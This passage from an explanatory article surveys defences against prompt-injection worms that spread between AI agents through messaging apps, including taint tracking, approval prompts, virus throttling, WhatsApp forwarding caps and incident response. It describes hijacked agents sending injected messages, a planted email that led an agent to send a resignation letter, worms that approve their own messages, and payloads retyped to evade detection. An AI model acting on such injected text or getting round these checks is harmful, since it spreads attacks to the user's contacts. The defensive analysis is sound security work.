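Retyped copies are harder to detect. The measure that allows for slight variations might still match a light rewording, but the chains in the AgentWorm study changed more than that over several hops. Cohen and colleagues tested the detector on new payloads and new emails but not on attacks adapted to it, and they describe it as raising the attacker's effort. A phone version would also have to check the message the app is about to send, because an agent that uses the forward function doesn't write the text out.

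### Restricting an agent after it has read outside text

In their cross-platform worm study, Zha and Wang propose that the software around the model track where text came from and restrict what the agent can do after reading it. This defence doesn't require anyone to recognise a payload.

Part of the defence deals with re-entry, where an agent saves outside text and later rereads it. The software labels the saved file as tainted, and the agent can't load it while able to take risky actions, such as sending messages. An ordinary program may still check the file and return a short result, such as "valid". Only an administrator can change the files that hold the agent's core instructions.

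Memory needs a different rule, because an agent that can't remember anything new isn't much use. The agent may propose an entry, which goes into a separate store that doesn't load automatically. The software moves the entry to the main memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source and has an expiry date, among other conditions. It could accept a preference for window seats, for example, but would reject a rule about whom to message in future.

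The remaining part matters most for phones, where a worm may not need to save anything. Once the agent has read text from outside, the software treats it as contaminated:

contaminated agent + high-risk action → refuse, or ask for approval

A contaminated agent can still summarise, sort and analyse text, but it can't send messages on its own. The model can't override this restriction or remove the contamination label. The restriction ends only after a reset or an outside check.

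Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their demonstrated attacks on one of the three agent programs without disrupting ordinary work. They give no figures for delays or wrongly blocked actions, so the claim about ordinary work is hard to assess. They also tried simpler restrictions on the same program. Preventing the agent from sending messages stopped the spread, though the worm stayed on the infected agent. With file writing blocked instead, the worm still spread but didn't persist. A defence that protects only the agent's files or memory therefore won't stop a worm that copies itself immediately.

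The study includes a proof that no worm of this kind can persist and spread under the defence. The proof assumes that the software controls every risky action and every reading of stored text, and that its labels survive between sessions. It also assumes that the software refuses risky actions by a contaminated agent. The design allows a person to approve those actions, so the guarantee doesn't hold if a user approves the worm's message.

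The first assumption is hard to meet on a phone. An agent that taps the screen sends a message with the same kind of action it uses to open a menu, so the software has to identify what each button does. An agent that calls an app's "send message" function is much easier to control. The software also can't label individual messages inside WhatsApp, so it would have to treat everything in a chat as outside text.

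The agent could then be much less useful to the user. It has to read a chat before replying, so every reply would need approval and automatic replies would stop. Some tasks could still run without approval. A small program could pick a delivery code out of a text message and pass only the digits to the agent. Similarly, one agent could read a chat about dinner and send a second agent only a date and time, in a fixed format that leaves no room for a payload. The second agent would then write to the restaurant.

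### Asking the user before sending

A confirmation request gives a person the chance to stop a copy before it leaves the phone. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker planted an email that made a browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. Anyone who read a request to approve that letter would presumably refuse, but a worm's message might look more like ordinary chat.

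OpenAI also has a check called Safe Url, which applies when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. The system either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI describes the check mainly for links, searches and web pages, so it may not cover chat messages, especially since a self-copying message may contain nothing private.

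How a product groups its approval requests can matter more than how careful the user is. Suppose a careless user approves 90% of requests. If one request covers a whole batch of 150 messages, 90% of batches go out and R falls only to 1.01. If the agent asks about each message and the user switches it off at the first refusal, about nine messages go out on average and R falls to 0.07. With per-message requests, even a user who approves 99% would let through only about 77 messages on average, for an R of 0.58.

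This assumes that the user judges each request separately. A real person might approve 20 identical messages and then approve the rest without looking, or might become suspicious sooner. An "allow all" button would turn the separate requests back into a batch.

People soon tire of frequent approval requests. The OpenClaw owner grew tired of spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on them. A product could ask for approval only when a message is unusual, such as when it goes to a new recipient or a group, or includes text copied from another chat. The request should show the full text and the recipient's name, because a summary written by the hijacked agent could leave out the payload.

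The agent must also be unable to press the approval button. Mannan and van Oorschot warned in 2005 that a worm might confirm its own messages on the user's behalf. A phone agent is built to press buttons, so an approval window it can reach offers little protection. Asking for a fingerprint would be safer. Mannan and van Oorschot suggested a picture puzzle for people sending files or links, but that is a weaker barrier now that models can read images.

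### Limiting whom the agent can write to

Reply-only permission lets an agent reply only in the chat it is reading. As with auto-replies, this brings the reproduction number R to zero in one-to-one chats if the software also keeps text from one chat out of the others. It also prevents the agent from telling Anna that her friend is running late unless Anna has just written. Group chats need a separate rule.

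A less restrictive version takes the recipients from the user's request. If the user says "tell Anna I'm late", the software lets the agent write only to Anna during that task. A request to "deal with my messages" would allow replies but no new conversations. The weak point is ambiguous names, which the user would have to clarify before the agent reads any messages.

#### Virus throttling

Limits on new recipients have a longer history. Matthew Williamson, then at Hewlett-Packard, built a "virus throttle" that slowed a computer's connections to machines it didn't normally contact. In tests, it stopped a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. He then applied the idea to email, where a virus sends messages to many different addresses much faster than a person does.

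In 2004, Williamson and Parry adapted the throttle to instant messaging. The server keeps a short list of the people each user has recently written to. Messages to people on the list go through normally. In the preferred version, a message to anyone else also goes through, but it adds an entry to a queue that the server clears at a fixed rate. If the queue gets too long, the server blocks further messages to new people and asks the user whether the queued ones are genuine.

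The researchers tested the method on 72 days of messages at Hewlett-Packard. With a list of five recent contacts, most users had fewer than 10% of their messages queued. The researchers found that a limit of one new contact a minute would bother people least, but suggested one a day to restrict a worm effectively. Users with the longest contact lists would send the fewest worm messages before the server blocked them, which helps because those users can spread a worm furthest.

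Mannan and van Oorschot doubted that ordinary people would accept this. The Hewlett-Packard users sent fewer than 2.5 messages a day on average, while users of the public chat service that Mannan and van Oorschot studied sent 334. The throttle also didn't cover group chats, and a worm could monitor whom the user wrote to before spreading, then start with those people.

With a list of five and a queue of two, a hijacked agent could reach about seven people before the block. If the user then stops the agent, R is about 0.05 in the worked example. Mannan and van Oorschot worried that even so few messages could sustain an epidemic. For that to happen, about one recipient in seven would need to have an agent that passed the payload on. In the example, fewer than one in a hundred do.

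The method may suit phone agents better than it suited people. The software can strictly limit the agent's messages without limiting those the user types. Few people need an agent to start more than a handful of conversations a day.

Unlike a limit on the total, an hourly limit works well only if somebody uses the extra time to stop hijacked agents. An agent that may write to five new people an hour can still reach all 150 contacts in 30 hours, so R stays at 1.125 unless somebody intervenes. But the average copy goes out after about 15 hours, so a worm that would have doubled every 12 minutes takes nearly four days to double, and one that would have doubled every 35 hours takes about five days. If users or companies stop each hijacked agent after ten hours, it has reached only 50 people and R is 0.375.

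### What messaging services can do

#### Forwarding caps

WhatsApp has the best-known limits on forwarding. Users can forward a message to up to five chats at once, or to one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times.

WhatsApp says its earlier limits reduced the number of forwards worldwide by 25%. That figure describes people, who may decide that a message isn't worth sending again. As MacRumors pointed out, the limits don't prevent mass forwarding but make it take more repetitive effort. Repetition wouldn't deter an agent, which could forward a message to five chats 30 times in a row, although each round adds steps at which it might fail.

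WhatsApp's labels on frequently forwarded messages are also incomplete. *Don't Break the Chain* analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics in Brazil. It found that when WhatsApp had labelled content as forwarded many times, 59% of the duplicates lacked that label. It also concluded that users could easily get around the forwarding limits. Those limits may not apply at all to a payload that the agent retypes.

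A stricter cap would limit how many chats in total can receive the same text from one agent. The worked example shows why such a cap should count people as well as chats. In this table, the assumed share of people with a suitable agent is still 30%, and the other rates are also unchanged.

| What each hijacked agent can do | People reached | R |
|---|---|---|
| Write to all contacts | 150 | 1.125 |
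| Write to five chats at a time, with no limit on the total | 150 | 1.125 |
| Write to five individual chats in total | 5 | 0.0375 |
| Post in one group with nine other members | 9 | 0.0675 |
| Post in one group with 200 other members | 200 | 1.5 |

A cap of five individual chats cuts R by a factor of 30, but at these rates a single post in a group with at least 134 other members brings it back above 1. R may be lower in practice for large groups, since many agents won't read a busy chat before the payload scrolls out of view. Even so, an agent should probably need separate permission to post in large groups.

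#### What encryption hides

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end by default, so it can't read the text on its servers or search it for a known payload. It can still detect suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly messaging many people, and use that to throttle the account or ban it for spam, as it did during the SORVEPOTEL outbreak.

The app on the phone has the readable text, so it can count forwards or compare messages without exposing them to the server. The service can also get a readable copy if a recipient reports a suspicious message, and a company that hosts the agent's model already has one.

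A service might also set tighter limits on the agents of people with many contacts. This makes more sense than cutting those people off, which would be very unpopular. An article in SC Media argued that protecting the best-connected users of an instant-messaging network would make it much harder for a virus to spread. But in an earlier study of a network of about 50,000 users, which Mannan and van Oorschot describe, removing the best-connected 10% still left 90% of the remaining users connected to one another. It nearly doubled the number of steps between them, though, which would slow a worm and give people time to react.

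#### Rules on automated accounts

A messaging service can try to keep agents out altogether. WhatsApp's terms forbid unauthorised automated messaging, but people connect OpenClaw agents to the app anyway.

In December 2025, users reported that WeChat logged them out after ByteDance's phone assistant, Doubao, had operated the app, and ByteDance switched off Doubao's ability to use WeChat. Blocking all agents is a more effective control because a worm of this kind can't spread through an app that no agent can use. But users also lose everything useful an agent could do there, including reading messages aloud to someone who can't see the screen. A messaging service could keep some of those uses by offering agents an official connection with its own permissions and sending limits, which would also let it identify messages from agents.

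### After a suspected case

A user might first notice a strange message sent under their name, or hear about one from a friend. Nobody has yet had to clean up a confirmed worm that spread between phone agents, so these steps are inferred from how such a worm would work.

1. Stop the agent sending. The user should withdraw its permission to use the messaging app, or switch off its control of the screen. A chat-connected agent also needs its link to the messaging account removed. Telling the agent to stop isn't reliable, because it may still be following the payload. Closing the chat isn't enough either, since a notification or scheduled task could start the agent again.

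2. Preserve the logs. Before deleting anything, the user should save the original message, its sender and time, the agent's record of its actions, and a list of everyone who received a copy. The version of the agent and its settings are useful too. These records belong somewhere that no agent will read them. The agent's developer and the messaging service can use them to look for other cases, and a company that controls the agent's servers may be able to suspend sending for everyone while it investigates.

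3. Remove the message and any stored copies. A person should do this by hand while the agent is off, because an agent that goes looking for the payload has to read it again. The message may be in the original chat, in chats where the agent sent copies, and in the agent's memory, standing instructions or task list. If the app can delete a message for everyone, the user should use that option for the copies. Restarting the agent doesn't clear saved text, as the AgentWorm trials showed.

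4. Warn contacts by another route. A phone call is safest, because a warning in the same chat might lead someone to ask their agent what is going on. The user shouldn't quote or forward the payload. Contacts need to know that they should keep their agents out of the chat, delete the message themselves and check whether their agent has already sent anything. People with agents and members of large groups come first, and a second person can start calling them while the user is still saving the logs. In the worked example, if half of the recipients deleted their copies before their agents read them, R would fall from 1.125 to 0.56. That is realistic when agents check messages every 12 hours, but not when they answer within two minutes.
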